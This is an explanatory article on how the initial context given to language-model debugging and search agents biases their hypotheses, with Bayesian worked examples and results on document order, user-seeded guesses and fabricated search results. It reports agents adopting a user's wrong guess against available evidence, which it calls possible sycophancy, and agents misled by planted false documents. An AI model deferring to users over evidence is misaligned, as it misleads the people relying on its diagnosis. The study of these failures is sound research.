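# How the initial context given to language-model agents shapes their hypotheses and investigation paths

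## What is an agent's initial context, and when does it bias an investigation?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by repeatedly calling a tool, such as a search or a command line, reading the result, and choosing its next step. Software teams use such agents to find bugs and diagnose faults in running systems. Before its first action, the agent has already received a description of the problem, some instructions and usually some evidence. This initial context steers the agent towards some explanations of the fault and away from others. People often supply it for that reason, and a good bug report can save hours. But a misleading report can send the agent after the wrong cause, and the two cases look much the same from outside because the agent follows a hint in both.

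### What the agent has read before it acts

The harness is the software around the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. Some writers keep the word "scaffold" for the instructions and tool definitions that exist before the model runs, though *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that the harness keeps rebuilding this material during the run, so scaffold and harness are hard to separate. The harness matters for an investigation because it controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, and when it may stop, three items from the list in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026).

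*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines its instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's message into a single prompt. If the model responds with a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model responds with a message and no tool call.

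The context is everything the model can read at a given step, and the context window is the limit on its length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The initial context is what the agent can read before its first action. The trajectory is the sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results that follows. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. If the opening message names a suspected cause, the model therefore processes it again at every step, until the conversation grows too long and the harness replaces the conversation with a summary.

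Most of an initial context does not come from the person who wants the bug fixed. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a guide to the company's coding agent Claude Code, simulates a session that opens with a one-line request to fix a login bug. Users get a 401 error, the code for a refused login, after their access token refreshes. The request takes up 45 tokens. The items that load before it add up to 7,850, among them general instructions, project notes and the agent's own notes from earlier sessions. The figures are illustrative, but the proportion is worth keeping in mind. For a debugging task the parts are roughly these:

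| Part of the initial context | Who or what selects it | How it can point to a cause |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | The maker of the harness | They set habits, such as running the tests before reading the code |
| Tools and permissions | The maker, and the user's settings | Evidence that no tool can reach drops out of the inquiry |
| Standing project notes | The development team, often before the fault arose | They describe some parts of the code and pass over others |
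| Notes from earlier sessions | Earlier runs of the agent | They can carry over old suspicions |
| Working directory, code branch, recent changes | The harness, automatically | Recent changes become natural suspects |
| The problem report | The user | It describes a symptom and may name a cause |
| Logs, error traces, code excerpts | The user, an alert rule or a search program | They show one part of the system in detail |

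Agents also select context for other agents. In Anthropic's simulated session, the main agent hands some research to a second one, which starts without the earlier conversation and works from a task description the main agent wrote. If the main agent already has a theory, it can pass that theory to the second agent through the description.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness by its aim of giving the model everything useful at each step and nothing irrelevant or misleading. A debugging agent's harness cannot fully meet that standard at the start, because which logs are relevant depends on the cause, which nobody knows yet. Whoever picks the material has to guess. Anthropic advises users to be specific, for instance by naming the file that holds the bug, so that the agent reads fewer files. This saves effort if the user names the right file, but misdirects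 the agent if the bug is somewhere else.

### When following a hint is reasonable

An agent that changes its mind because of its starting material may be doing exactly what it should. Bayes' rule gives the standard for how far to move. For two rival causes A and B and a piece of evidence E, it reads:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

In words, the odds of A against B after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under A divided by its probability under B. If the ratio is 1, the evidence is equally probable under both and doesn't help decide between them, however well it fits A.

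Suppose the 401 errors have one of two causes, each with an initial probability of 0.5. Either the refresh code cancels tokens too early (A), or the clocks on two servers disagree and one server rejects tokens that the other has just issued (B). The agent then receives a log excerpt that is four times more likely under A than under B. The odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, so the probability of A rises to 0.8. Moving to 0.8 follows the evidence, so an agent that stays at 0.5 out of caution is making a mistake.

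Now suppose that a colleague who already suspected A chose the excerpt. Someone who searches a long log for lines that fit A will probably find some. Say the colleague would find an excerpt like this one with probability 0.95 if A were true and 0.80 if B were true. The agent's evidence is now that someone looking for such lines found some. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, and the probability of A should rise only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 0.54.

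The two cases differ only in how the excerpt reached the agent. The error also grows with repetition. Two such excerpts, taken at face value and treated as independent, would raise the probability of A to 0.94, while the corrected figure is about 0.59. A failed search by the colleague would have been far more informative than the successful one, because failure has a probability of 0.05 under A and 0.20 under B. An honest report of that failure should have lowered the probability of A to 0.2, but people seldom include failed searches in bug reports.

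The example deliberately omits the possibility that the colleague had good grounds for suspecting A, in which case the suspicion is itself evidence and should change the starting odds. An agent usually cannot tell whether this is so, because the context rarely records who picked an excerpt, how much material they picked it from, or what they had in mind. If the agent assumes the excerpt is a fair sample, it can reason correctly from that assumption and still end up at 0.8, because the distortion lies in the selection. A warning to reason more carefully would help only an agent that has a fair sample and misreads it.

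To show bias, an experimenter has to vary something that carries no information about the truth, or else work out how much the starting material should change a good reasoner's answer. It isn't enough that agents give different answers after different starting material, because different evidence should lead to different answers. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) took the first approach in one test, keeping the same documents on a page of search results but swapping the positions of two of them. The order had a larger effect on agents that had to search than on agents that received all the evidence at once.

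### Three routes from the starting point to the result

An agent's starting point can affect how it reads later evidence, what it searches for, and when it stops. A single run can go wrong in all three ways, and each shows up differently in the trajectory. Xiao and Yu distinguish some of these failures by recording whether counter-evidence (evidence for a rival of the agent's hypothesis) appeared in the search results, whether the agent opened it, and whether the final answer was still wrong.

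Anchoring means giving the first information one receives more weight than its value as evidence warrants. The term comes from research on human estimates. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at a number, say whether African countries' share of United Nations membership was higher or lower than that number, and then estimate the share. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that started from 10 and 45 per cent in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Any effect of the wheel's number is bias because the number has no value as evidence. Bias from a log excerpt is harder to identify because the excerpt nearly always has some value as evidence.

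The anchor can also come from a person's own first steps. In another of their experiments, students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight, which is 40,320. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw the sequence start with 8 × 7 × 6 and 512 among those who saw it start with 1 × 2 × 3.

*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the human research, describes a 1967 experiment by Peterson and DuCharme that is closer to debugging because the evidence arrived over time. People drew coloured chips and judged which of two urns the chips came from. The first thirty draws favoured one urn and the next thirty favoured the other, so the evidence was even after sixty draws. The participants still tended to favour the urn suggested by the early draws. An agent with the same fault would find the clock mismatch between the two servers, treat it as a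 side issue, and go on blaming the refresh code.

**Searching.** An agent does not only receive evidence but also goes and gets it, and its current hypothesis supplies the words it searches with. This makes a loop:

suspected cause → search terms → results that contain those terms → more confidence in the suspected cause → further searches with the same terms

The agent that suspects the refresh code searches for "refreshToken" and gets a page of files about refreshing tokens. It opens them, finds something untidy, which is true of most code, and searches for the functions it has just read about. The settings that keep the servers' clocks in step contain none of these words, so they never appear in the results. After six searches the agent has a great deal of material about token refresh and none about clocks. A search for "refreshToken" would have returned those files whichever cause was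 the real one, so their appearance has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The query has filtered the evidence just as the colleague did, and the agent has less excuse for overlooking this because the query is in its own trajectory.

Confirmation bias is seeking or interpreting evidence in a way that favours a hypothesis already held. Nickerson stresses that people usually do this unwittingly, unlike a lawyer deliberately building a case for a client. Much of the experimental work on how people seek evidence goes back to Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to find it by proposing their own triplets. He told them whether each triplet fitted the rule, which was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six students got it right at their first announcement. Many proposed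 triplets such as 8, 10, 12, were told each time that these fitted, and announced a narrower rule about intervals of two.

Wason's opening triplet was in effect an initial context. It was true, it came from someone the students had reason to trust, and it suggested a rule narrower than the real one. Students also tended to keep their first idea. Of the 22 first announced rules that were wrong, 18 contained at least part of the reason the student had given for the first test.

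Searching where a hypothesis points is not wrong in itself. Nickerson reports Wetherick's 1962 objection that someone who proposes 3, 5, 7 may be trying to confirm "numbers that go up by two" or to eliminate "even numbers", and the triplet alone does not show which. Similarly, an agent's search for "refreshToken" might be the start of a fair test of A. A better indication of fairness is whether the agent ever runs a check whose outcome would differ between A and B, such as comparing the time on the two servers.

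**Stopping.** Premature commitment means settling on one explanation before testing its plausible rivals. The other two routes can cause it without any separate weakness in the agent. For example, an agent might report a cause as soon as its probability reaches 0.75. If it takes the colleague's excerpt at face value, it reaches 0.8 and stops, but if it allows for the colleague having selected the excerpt, it reaches only 0.54 and keeps working. In a basic loop like the one Bolin describes, the model's final message ends the turn whether or not the diagnosis is right, unless someone has built in a check.

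Wason's students whose first announcement was wrong had made 3.68 tests on average before it, compared with 8.0 for those whose first announcement was right. He had asked everyone to use as few tests as possible, but also to make an announcement only when highly confident. Studies of agents' trajectories are needed to find out whether agents on real systems narrow their hypotheses this early.

Doctors call the same failure premature closure. Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017), in *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, watched recordings of 70 simulated emergencies led by 25 first-year doctors and found premature closure in 78.6 per cent of the sessions and anchoring in 75.7 per cent. The two tended to occur together, but this link is weaker evidence than it looks because one of the two questionnaire items used to score premature closure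 asked about a tendency to anchor on a salient feature early on. The doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 57 sessions, so at least 42 sessions had both premature closure and a correct diagnosis. A score that counts only correct answers will therefore miss the defect in an investigation that stops too early but reaches the right answer by luck.

### What the human labels carry over

A language model may produce the same pattern of answers as a biased person for reasons that have no close human counterpart, so using the human name for a bias doesn't mean the human explanation applies. Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring in people to adjustment that starts from a given value and stops too soon, and they did not attribute the biases they described to wishful thinking. Nickerson distinguishes people who defend a belief they care about from people who have no stake in the answer but are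 still biased.

Xiao and Yu are cautious about causes and write of behavioural "signatures". When a user's wrong guess lowered their agents' accuracy, they judged the result compatible with confirmation bias, trust in the user, or sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with the user's stated view. In one model, the searches leaned towards the user's candidate and repeated its name. Because the search tool ranked documents by matching words, repeating the name would have brought up documents in the candidate's favour even if the model had no preference for it. The experiment could not separate this effect from a preference in the model. A search tool that matches meanings instead of words might fix the problem if it comes from repeating the name, but would do little if the model is deferring to its user.

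## Does it matter which evidence an agent sees first?

Xiao and Yu changed many of the agents' answers just by swapping two search results. The effect was large for some models, but the test conditions made a large effect more likely. The agents could make only three tool calls, and the results set just two documents against each other, so a slight preference for whichever came first could decide the answer. In longer searches, position in a list has mattered much less.

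### A search experiment with invented facts

Xiao and Yu built small fictional worlds, so that a model could not rely on memory and the experimenters knew which answer each document supported. A program fills sentence templates with invented names, dates and relationships. Each world has 19 to 29 documents, and the median document is only 17 or 18 words long. Some support the right answer, some support a wrong one, and the rest are irrelevant. The same harness also served for experiments on seeded hypotheses, dead-end histories and corrective instructions. A trial goes like this:

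1. The agent receives a question and two tools, one for searching and one for opening a document.
2. It writes a query, and the search tool returns up to three documents, each with a title and a nine-word snippet.
3. It opens a document to read the full text, or searches again.
4. It answers when it is ready or when its budget runs out. Searches and openings both count towards the budget, which is 3 calls in the order experiment, 8 with seeded hypotheses and 12 with dead-end histories.
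5. A language model from a different family grades the answer as correct, incorrect or "no choice".

The harness logs each of these steps, and every model gets the same worlds under both conditions. The ten models are Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5 from Anthropic; GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI; Alibaba's Qwen3-Next; Z.AI's GLM-5; and MiniMax's M2.5.

### Swapping two search results

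In one world, the question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents support the correct answer, Ines Ashdown, and two others name Maren Morrow. The agent's first search always returns the same three documents: one for Morrow, one for Ashdown and one irrelevant. The wrong-first condition lists the Morrow document first and the Ashdown document second, and the right-first condition reverses their order.

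The order effect for a model is the average difference between the two conditions over n worlds:

effect = (1/n) × Σ [Z(wrong first) − Z(right first)]

Z is 1 if the agent adopts the wrong candidate in that world and 0 otherwise. An answer counts as adoption if it is graded "incorrect" and contains the wrong candidate's full name. An effect of +20 percentage points means putting the wrong document first added a net 20 wrong answers per hundred worlds.

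| Model | Order effect while searching, points (95% interval) | Order effect with all the evidence in the prompt, points | Searching runs with no choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | +21.3 (15.1 to 27.8) | +0.5 | 64% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +16.5 (11.0 to 22.5) | 0.0 | 67% |
| Sonnet 5 | +15.0 (7.2 to 22.6) | 0.0 | 14% |
| Opus 5 | +26.0 (19.8 to 32.5) | 0.0 | 3% |
| Fable 5 | +9.6 (uncertain, see below) | 0.0 | 27% |
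| GPT-5.6 Luna | +33.0 (26.2 to 39.7) | −1.0 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +45.5 (37.7 to 52.3) | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | +34.5 (27.0 to 41.7) | +7.5 | 53% |
| GLM-5 | +7.6 (4.1 to 12.1) | 0.0 | 89% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +66.0 (58.1 to 72.4) | +0.5 | 21% |

Xiao and Yu detected an effect of document order in nine of the ten models, ranging from +7.6 to +66 percentage points. The tenth, Fable 5, returned so many empty responses that its true effect could lie anywhere from −8.5 to +28.5 points. MiniMax M2.5 mostly named whichever candidate came first. It adopted the wrong candidate in about 69 per cent of worlds when the wrong document came first, and in about 3 per cent when the right one did. Stronger models were not reliably less affected; GPT-5.6 Sol, the more capable of the two OpenAI models, showed a larger effect than Luna.

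These percentages probably overstate how much weight the agents gave to order. An agent that reads the two rival documents on the first page has one source for each candidate, so its odds are about 1:1. Suppose it treats the top position as slight evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.05. The probability of the first candidate rises only to 0.51, but an agent that always names the more probable candidate will now name the first one every time. A tiny shift in belief could therefore produce an effect of 100 points. The shift is still an error here, because the experimenters set the order and it was not evidence for either candidate. Ordinary search engines are designed to rank better pages higher, so giving a small weight to rank might be sensible when using one.

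Many runs ended with the agent declining to choose, which is a reasonable response when it cannot break a tie. In a wrong-first run on the Stellenbrook world, Haiku 4.5 searched once and opened both documents, which used up its three calls. It answered that the sources conflicted. It would have had to use a call on another search to discover that Ashdown has three documents and Morrow has two.

The order effect counts a refusal to choose as not adopting the wrong candidate, so a model that rarely chooses gets a low score even if order sways the choices it does make. GLM-5 has the smallest effect in the table, but it made a choice in only 17 of the 198 wrong-first runs in the comparison, and it chose the wrong candidate in at least 15 of those. The table therefore can't be used to rank models by how well they resist order effects.

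### When the agent gets all the evidence at once

For comparison, Xiao and Yu tested the models without tools, putting all five relevant documents in the prompt with either a wrong or a right one first. The order had no detected effect on wrong answers for nine of the ten models. Qwen3-Next was the exception, with a difference of +7.5 points.

The results are consistent with Xiao and Yu's view that searching makes agents more sensitive to order, but the two settings also differ in other ways. When all the documents are in the prompt, the model gets full texts instead of snippets, without having to open them. It also sees three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so it can follow the majority, whereas the searching agent's first page was evenly split. The experimenters shuffled the other four documents separately for each condition, so more than the first position changed.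 The five documents also total only about 90 words, and a model that gives even weight to 90 words of text might not do the same with a long log or fifty source files. Xiao and Yu accept much of this and say that they are comparing the settings as a whole, not isolating any one part.

Earlier versions of the harness give some evidence about how a limit on opening documents changes the order effect. In one version, an agent could get past the three-call limit by issuing several calls in the same turn, and Opus 5's order effect was +7.0 points. When the harness enforced the limit on every call, the effect was +36.0. The extra calls therefore seem to have reduced Opus 5's order effect. Haiku 4.5's effect hardly changed, at +31.0 and +32.0, so the call limit can't be the whole explanation. Both versions inserted a document at the top instead of swapping two, so they test order less cleanly than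 the final version.

The order of evidence could influence a model without causing more wrong answers. With all the evidence in the prompt, GLM-5 gave 60 correct answers out of 200 when a wrong document came first and 73 when a right one did. For Luna, the figures were 125 and 141. Nearly all the other answers were refusals to choose, which the order effect does not count. Chance or the shuffling could explain differences of this size, but seeing a wrong document first may also have made the models less willing to choose.

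### Errors before and after opening the right document

An agent can answer wrongly because it never opened the document that supported the right candidate, or because it opened that document and still chose the wrong candidate. Xiao and Yu separated the wrong-first runs by these two causes and found that models differ a good deal in how often each occurs.

Opus 5 opened the right document in 58 of its 200 runs and never adopted the wrong candidate in those runs. It adopted the wrong candidate in 43 per cent of the other 142. Some of those answers only mentioned the wrong name, and removing the ones that a check identified lowers the figure to 37 per cent and the model's order effect from +26 to +23 points. Haiku 4.5 adopted the wrong candidate in all 24 runs in which it did not open the right document, and in 12 per cent of the runs in which it did.

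MiniMax M2.5 opened the right document in 181 runs but adopted the wrong candidate in 66 per cent of them. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 69 per cent of 193 runs. In those wrong runs, the agents had both documents in full and followed the one at the top of the list. Making these two agents open more documents would not obviously help, though it might help Opus 5.

The split is only descriptive, because each agent chose what to open. The runs in which Opus 5 opened the right document may differ from the rest in other ways. "Unopened" is also a little misleading. The snippet for the Ashdown document includes "was directed by Ines", so an agent could see that there was a rival candidate without opening anything.

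### Longer searches

An agent that investigates a real fault can usually make more than three calls. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that run many web searches and then write a report. They slipped fabricated documents into the search results for 100 research tasks. Each document supported a conclusion the team had confirmed was false, and the team counted the reports that endorsed it. One fabricated document raised the share of such reports from zero to 54.7 per cent, on average across two agent frameworks with three models each.

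In this setting, the position of the fabricated documents in the list hardly mattered. The rate was 66.2 per cent when they were at the front, 65.5 per cent when they were spread through the list and 64.5 per cent when they were at the back. Xiao and Yu's result may differ because their evidence was tied. Nothing suggests that the tasks of Zhu and colleagues offered one document that supported the false conclusion and one that directly contradicted it, so there was no tie for position to break. Zhu and colleagues' agents could also read much more before answering.

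Agents were more likely to endorse the false conclusion the later they met it. They endorsed it in 40.5 per cent of reports when they met it before the research began, 44.2 per cent when they met it during the research, and 85.5 per cent when they met it just before writing. If agents had anchored on what they read first, the pattern would have been the reverse. Zhu and colleagues suggest that later research lets an agent challenge or displace what it read early on. The results for WebThinker, one of the two frameworks, fit this explanation well, with a rate of 27.7 per cent for documents it met at the start and 87.7 per cent for documents it met at the end. Even so, 40.5 per cent is a high rate for a conclusion that no agent reached unprompted, so later research only partly corrected the effect of the early documents.

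*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested the effect of adding a false article at the top of an agent's first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 per cent, although thousands of other articles remained available and it could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls. It barely searched more, averaging 6.61 calls with the false article and 6.45 without it. Accuracy in a small group of people using the same search tool fell from 98 to 93 per cent. Shah and Ozgur hypothesise that over-reliance on the top result may explain the drop in GPT-5's accuracy. The experiment can't isolate the effect of order, because the comparison condition had no false article at any rank. The same article might have reduced accuracy as much in tenth place, but they did not test that.

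### Numbers as anchors

Experiments on search results record behaviour, so they can't explain why a model might lean towards what came first. Studies of numerical anchors get a little closer to an explanation because they examine the probabilities behind a model's answer, and sometimes its internal activity.

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, adapted Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune question for six small open models, the largest of which was Llama-2-7B. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and here the candidate answers were the 101 strings from "0%" to "100%". Valencia-Clavijo computed the model's probability for each, rescaled them to add up to 1, and took the average answer weighted by probability:

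expected answer = Σ i × p(i), for i from 0 to 100

The size of the anchoring effect is the expected answer after a high number minus the expected answer after a low one. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median difference across the six models was 7.17 percentage points. The difference was 20 points for people in the original experiment, though they answered one question and the models answered several. The anchor changed how the models spread probability over the whole range of answers. Such a change could reverse an agent's choice between two tied candidates.

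Valencia-Clavijo also estimated how much the anchor itself contributed. The prompt had four parts, and the three besides the anchor could each be present or absent, which gave eight combinations. For each one, he computed the log-probability of an answer with and without the anchor, then averaged the eight differences. This measure often disagreed with the models' behaviour. In GPT-Neo-125M, a high anchor usually raised the expected answer while the anchor's average contribution fell. We therefore can't infer how the model used the number from a shift in its answer, and Valencia-Clavijo makes no claim about internal mechanisms.

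In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see which parts carry an effect. They found the anchor's influence mainly in the early layers. They also tested larger models with two kinds of anchor. One was a comparison, such as asking whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords before asking for the number. The other was an irrelevant remark, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", before a question about the weight of a pelican.

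The comparison anchored GPT-4o on 36.7 per cent of questions and the reasoning model Qwen3 on 33.3 per cent, while the irrelevant remark anchored them on only 12.8 and 5.0 per cent. The irrelevant remark is the better test of bias, because a model might reasonably take the 2,500 in the comparison as a hint from the person asking. The stronger models were fairly robust on that test. Huang and colleagues found that reasoning before answering reduced anchoring but did not remove it. Neither study involved searching or documents, so it is a guess that the order of search results would have a similar effect.

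### Lists of candidate code

Debugging tools often give a model a list of functions and ask which one contains the fault. In *Order Matters!*, Rafi, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 a failing test, its error trace and a list of the functions the test had run, and asked them to rank the ten most suspicious functions. The study covered 501 faults in Java projects and 207 in Python projects.

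The experimenters changed only the order of the list. In the best order the faulty method came first and the rest followed in the order in which the program called them. The worst order was the exact reverse. They measured the orders in between with Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of methods in the same order as in the best list, and D is the number in the opposite order, so τ runs from 1 for the best list to −1 for the worst.

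GPT-4o mini ranked the faulty Java method first in 57.4 per cent of cases with the best order and 19.4 per cent with the worst. For Python, the rate fell from about 33 per cent to 2.6 per cent. Most of the Java drop had occurred by τ = 0.5, where the rate was 26.1 per cent, and a random order gave about 21 per cent. So the model did well mainly when the faulty method was at or near the very top, and otherwise did almost as badly as with the worst order. Order also mattered in short lists. In the shortest quarter of the prompts, which averaged six methods, the rate still fell from 79 to 44 per cent. The gap remained after the methods were renamed, which is evidence against the idea that the model had memorised these well-known faults.

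This seems to conflict with the finding that order hardly matters when a model has all the evidence at once. But here the model had to compare many pieces of code and find the fault itself, whereas Xiao and Yu's models compared five short statements that named the candidates.

Splitting the list largely removed the effect of order. When Rafi and colleagues presented the methods in groups of ten and carried the ranking forward from group to group, GPT-4o mini scored 43.3 per cent with the best order and 42.1 per cent with the worst. A developer who does not know where the fault is can't arrange the best order, so the fair comparison is with the full list in random order. Groups of ten scored about twice as high as that, but required more calls to the model.

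The study also tested orders that a developer could produce. Sorting the list with DepGraph, a separate program trained to locate faults, raised the score to 48.3 per cent. A method's early position in such a list is evidence that it is faulty, so favouring early methods is sensible. The model still did worse than DepGraph alone, which put the faulty method first in 59.7 per cent of cases.

No one seems to have published a repeat of this experiment on models from 2026, so its figures are best treated as historical. Two later studies of related tasks found smaller effects of position. *Beyond More Context* (2025), a study of code completion, reversed the order of the files in the prompt so that the most relevant came last. This improved results by 3 per cent for Python and made no measurable difference for Kotlin. Even the Python gain may be due to truncation, because the software cuts off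 the beginning of a prompt that is too long. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, reports that models detected vulnerabilities about equally well wherever they occurred within a function. However, the models in that test read one function from top to bottom and did not have to choose among many.

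## What happens when the user names a suspected cause?

People who report a fault often add a guess about its cause. The guess may be good evidence, unlike a document's position in a list, because the person may know the system well. Xiao and Yu tested the effect of a guess by adding it to a question as one sentence, in the same harness they used for document order. A wrong guess lowered two models' accuracy by more than 40 points and had no detectable effect on three others. A right guess helped most of the models.

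### One question in four versions

One of the invented worlds has the question "Who was the author of the Tannerholt Meridian Tables?" Three documents support the correct author, Dagny Vantiel, and three support Maren Corvane. The numbers are even, but the quality is not: the documents for Vantiel are firsthand records from the time, and those for Corvane are later attributions. The agent has eight tool calls, just enough for two searches and all six documents. Xiao and Yu gave each model four versions of the task:

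- **No seed:** the question alone.
- **Wrong user seed:** the question, then a sentence in which the user expresses a belief that it was Maren Corvane, admits to being unsure and asks the agent to check.
- **Correct user seed:** the same sentence with Dagny Vantiel's name.
- **Self-generated seed:** the question, then "Before searching, state your initial hypothesis in one sentence."

The table compares the wrong seed with no seed over 200 worlds per model. Counter-evidence here means a document that supports the correct author. Fable 5 is missing because it returned too many empty responses for a fair comparison.

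| Model | Accuracy lost, points | Search returned counter-evidence, % of runs (no seed → wrong seed) | Agent opened it, % of runs | Agent adopted the wrong name after opening it, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0 → 20.5 | 75.5 → 20.5 | 19 → 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5 → 34.5 | 75.5 → 33.0 | 1 → 0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5 → 66.0 | 58.0 → 25.5 | 2 → 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5 → 75.0 | 74.5 → 67.5 | 23 → 45 |
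| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5 → 75.3 | 75.5 → 73.7 | 1 → 25 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3 → 75.4 | 75.3 → 74.4 | 5 → 18 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 75.5 → 75.5 | 73.5 → 75.0 | 0 → 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | 79.5 → 80.5 | 76.5 → 78.0 | 1 → 1 |
| Opus 5 | −2.0 | 77.0 → 79.0 | 76.5 → 77.0 | 0 → 0 |

The correct seed raised accuracy by between 2.0 and 30.5 points, and the gain was detectable in seven of the nine models. Luna gained the most from a right guess and lost the most from a wrong one. If users are right with probability p, their guesses change Luna's average accuracy by

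30.5p − 43.5(1 − p)

points, which is positive when p is above about 0.59. A user who is right two times in three would add about 6 points on average, and one who is right half the time would take away about 6.5. For the three models with no detected loss, a user risks little by guessing.

Self-generated seeds changed accuracy by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and only the largest gain, GLM-5's, was detectable. This is weak evidence about how agents treat their own theories, because the names were invented. An agent had nothing to base a first guess on and may often have named someone other than the two candidates. A debugging agent that has read an error trace has much better grounds for its first theory and might be less likely to abandon it.

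### Where the wrong guess does its damage

Luna and Sol mostly failed to find the counter-evidence. Luna found it in 41 runs, opened it every time, and adopted the wrong name in only 12 per cent of those runs. Sol opened it in 66 runs and adopted the wrong name in none of them. These may have been easier worlds, but both models seem to have been able to use the evidence once they had it.

When the user guessed wrong, Qwen3-Next's searches still returned counter-evidence in 66 per cent of runs, but the model opened it in only 39 per cent of those runs, compared with 77 per cent when the user made no guess. Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 found and opened the counter-evidence about as often as they did without a guess, but followed the user's wrong guess more often afterwards. MiniMax M2.5 also followed the wrong guess more often, and it opened the counter-evidence somewhat less often.

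In the 401 error example, the user blames the token refresh code, but the real cause is a clock mismatch. An agent like Luna would never come across the clock settings. One like Qwen3-Next would see the settings file in its search results but ignore it, while one like GLM-5 might read the file and still blame the refresh code. All three would give the same wrong diagnosis, and only their trajectories would show where each went wrong.

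More capable models were not always better at resisting a user's wrong guess. Sol lost nearly as much accuracy as the less capable Luna, while Sonnet 4.6, an older model than Sonnet 5, had no detectable loss. In the six models that lost accuracy, the extra failures were mainly wrong answers rather than refusals to choose, which rose by at most 4.6 points.

### When the agent searches with the user's words

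The wrong seed changed what both Luna and Sol searched for. The share of Luna's queries that named the wrong candidate rose from 14 to 79 per cent, and the share of its result pages with more documents for that candidate than for the other rose from 40 to 84 per cent. For Sol, these shares rose from 15 to 68 per cent and from 38 to 77 per cent. This looks like an agent gathering support for a theory it already favours.

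However, the search tool matches words, so a query containing Corvane's name can fill all three places on the page with the three documents that support her. Even an impartial agent would have good reason to type her name, because the user asked it to check her.

Repeating the wrong name does not necessarily reduce accuracy. Opus 5 also used the wrong name more often after a wrong seed, in 29 per cent of queries compared with 16, but its accuracy did not fall, and its searches still returned counter-evidence in 79 per cent of runs. Luna's problem was that in most runs it never made a search that brought up the other author, even though it had calls left.

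### Confirmation bias, trust or sycophancy?

If an agent's bias persists even when the search tool cannot cause it, three explanations are still possible. The agent may have confirmation bias, favouring a hypothesis because it has adopted it, no matter who proposed it. It may trust the user and treat the user's belief as evidence. Or it may be sycophantic, agreeing with the user against the evidence it has.

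Some trust in the user's suspicion is reasonable. If users who name a suspected cause are right 70 per cent of the time, the agent should start by giving that cause a 70 per cent probability. That still leaves a 30 per cent chance that the user is wrong, which is good reason to use a few tool calls to test the alternative, especially when the user has asked the agent to check.

The stage at which a model fails is some evidence of why it fails. GLM-5 sometimes had the full firsthand record and still gave the user's answer. Sycophancy could produce this result, but so could too much trust in the user. In most of its runs, Luna had no evidence against the user's answer, so its answers fitted what it had read. Luna could still have been deferring to the user when it chose what to search for. Xiao and Yu point out that the self-generated seeds do not show which explanation is right, because they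 differed from the user seeds in content and correctness as well as source.

An experiment to separate the explanations would keep the documents and the wrong name the same, and change only how the name reaches the agent:

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated search words | Describe the candidate in words that occur in no document | The loss shrinks |
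| Trust in the user | State how often this user has been right, including a version with a name picked by coin toss | The loss grows with the user's record and disappears with the coin toss |
| Sycophancy | Attribute the guess to a third party and have the user doubt it | The loss disappears, or the agent leans towards the user's doubt |
| Confirmation bias | Have the agent adopt a randomly drawn name as its working hypothesis, with no opinion from the user | The loss remains |

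The experiment would also need a version in which the agent receives all the documents at the start, to distinguish poor searching from poor reading. More than one explanation may apply to the same model.

### Patients who have already diagnosed themselves

A user with a theory usually does more than name it once. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) used simulated patients that also chose which symptoms to stress. The team took 1,273 multiple-choice cases from a United States medical licensing question set. GPT-4o mini played each patient, once giving a full and neutral account and once convinced of a wrong answer. The biased patient emphasized whatever fitted that answer and played down the rest without leaving it out. Six models each questioned the patient for three rounds and then chose one of four options. The team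 ran the whole experiment three times.

| Model | Accuracy with neutral patient, % | Accuracy with biased patient, % | Drop, points | Drop when o1-mini gave the diagnosis, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | 19.5 | 11.2 |
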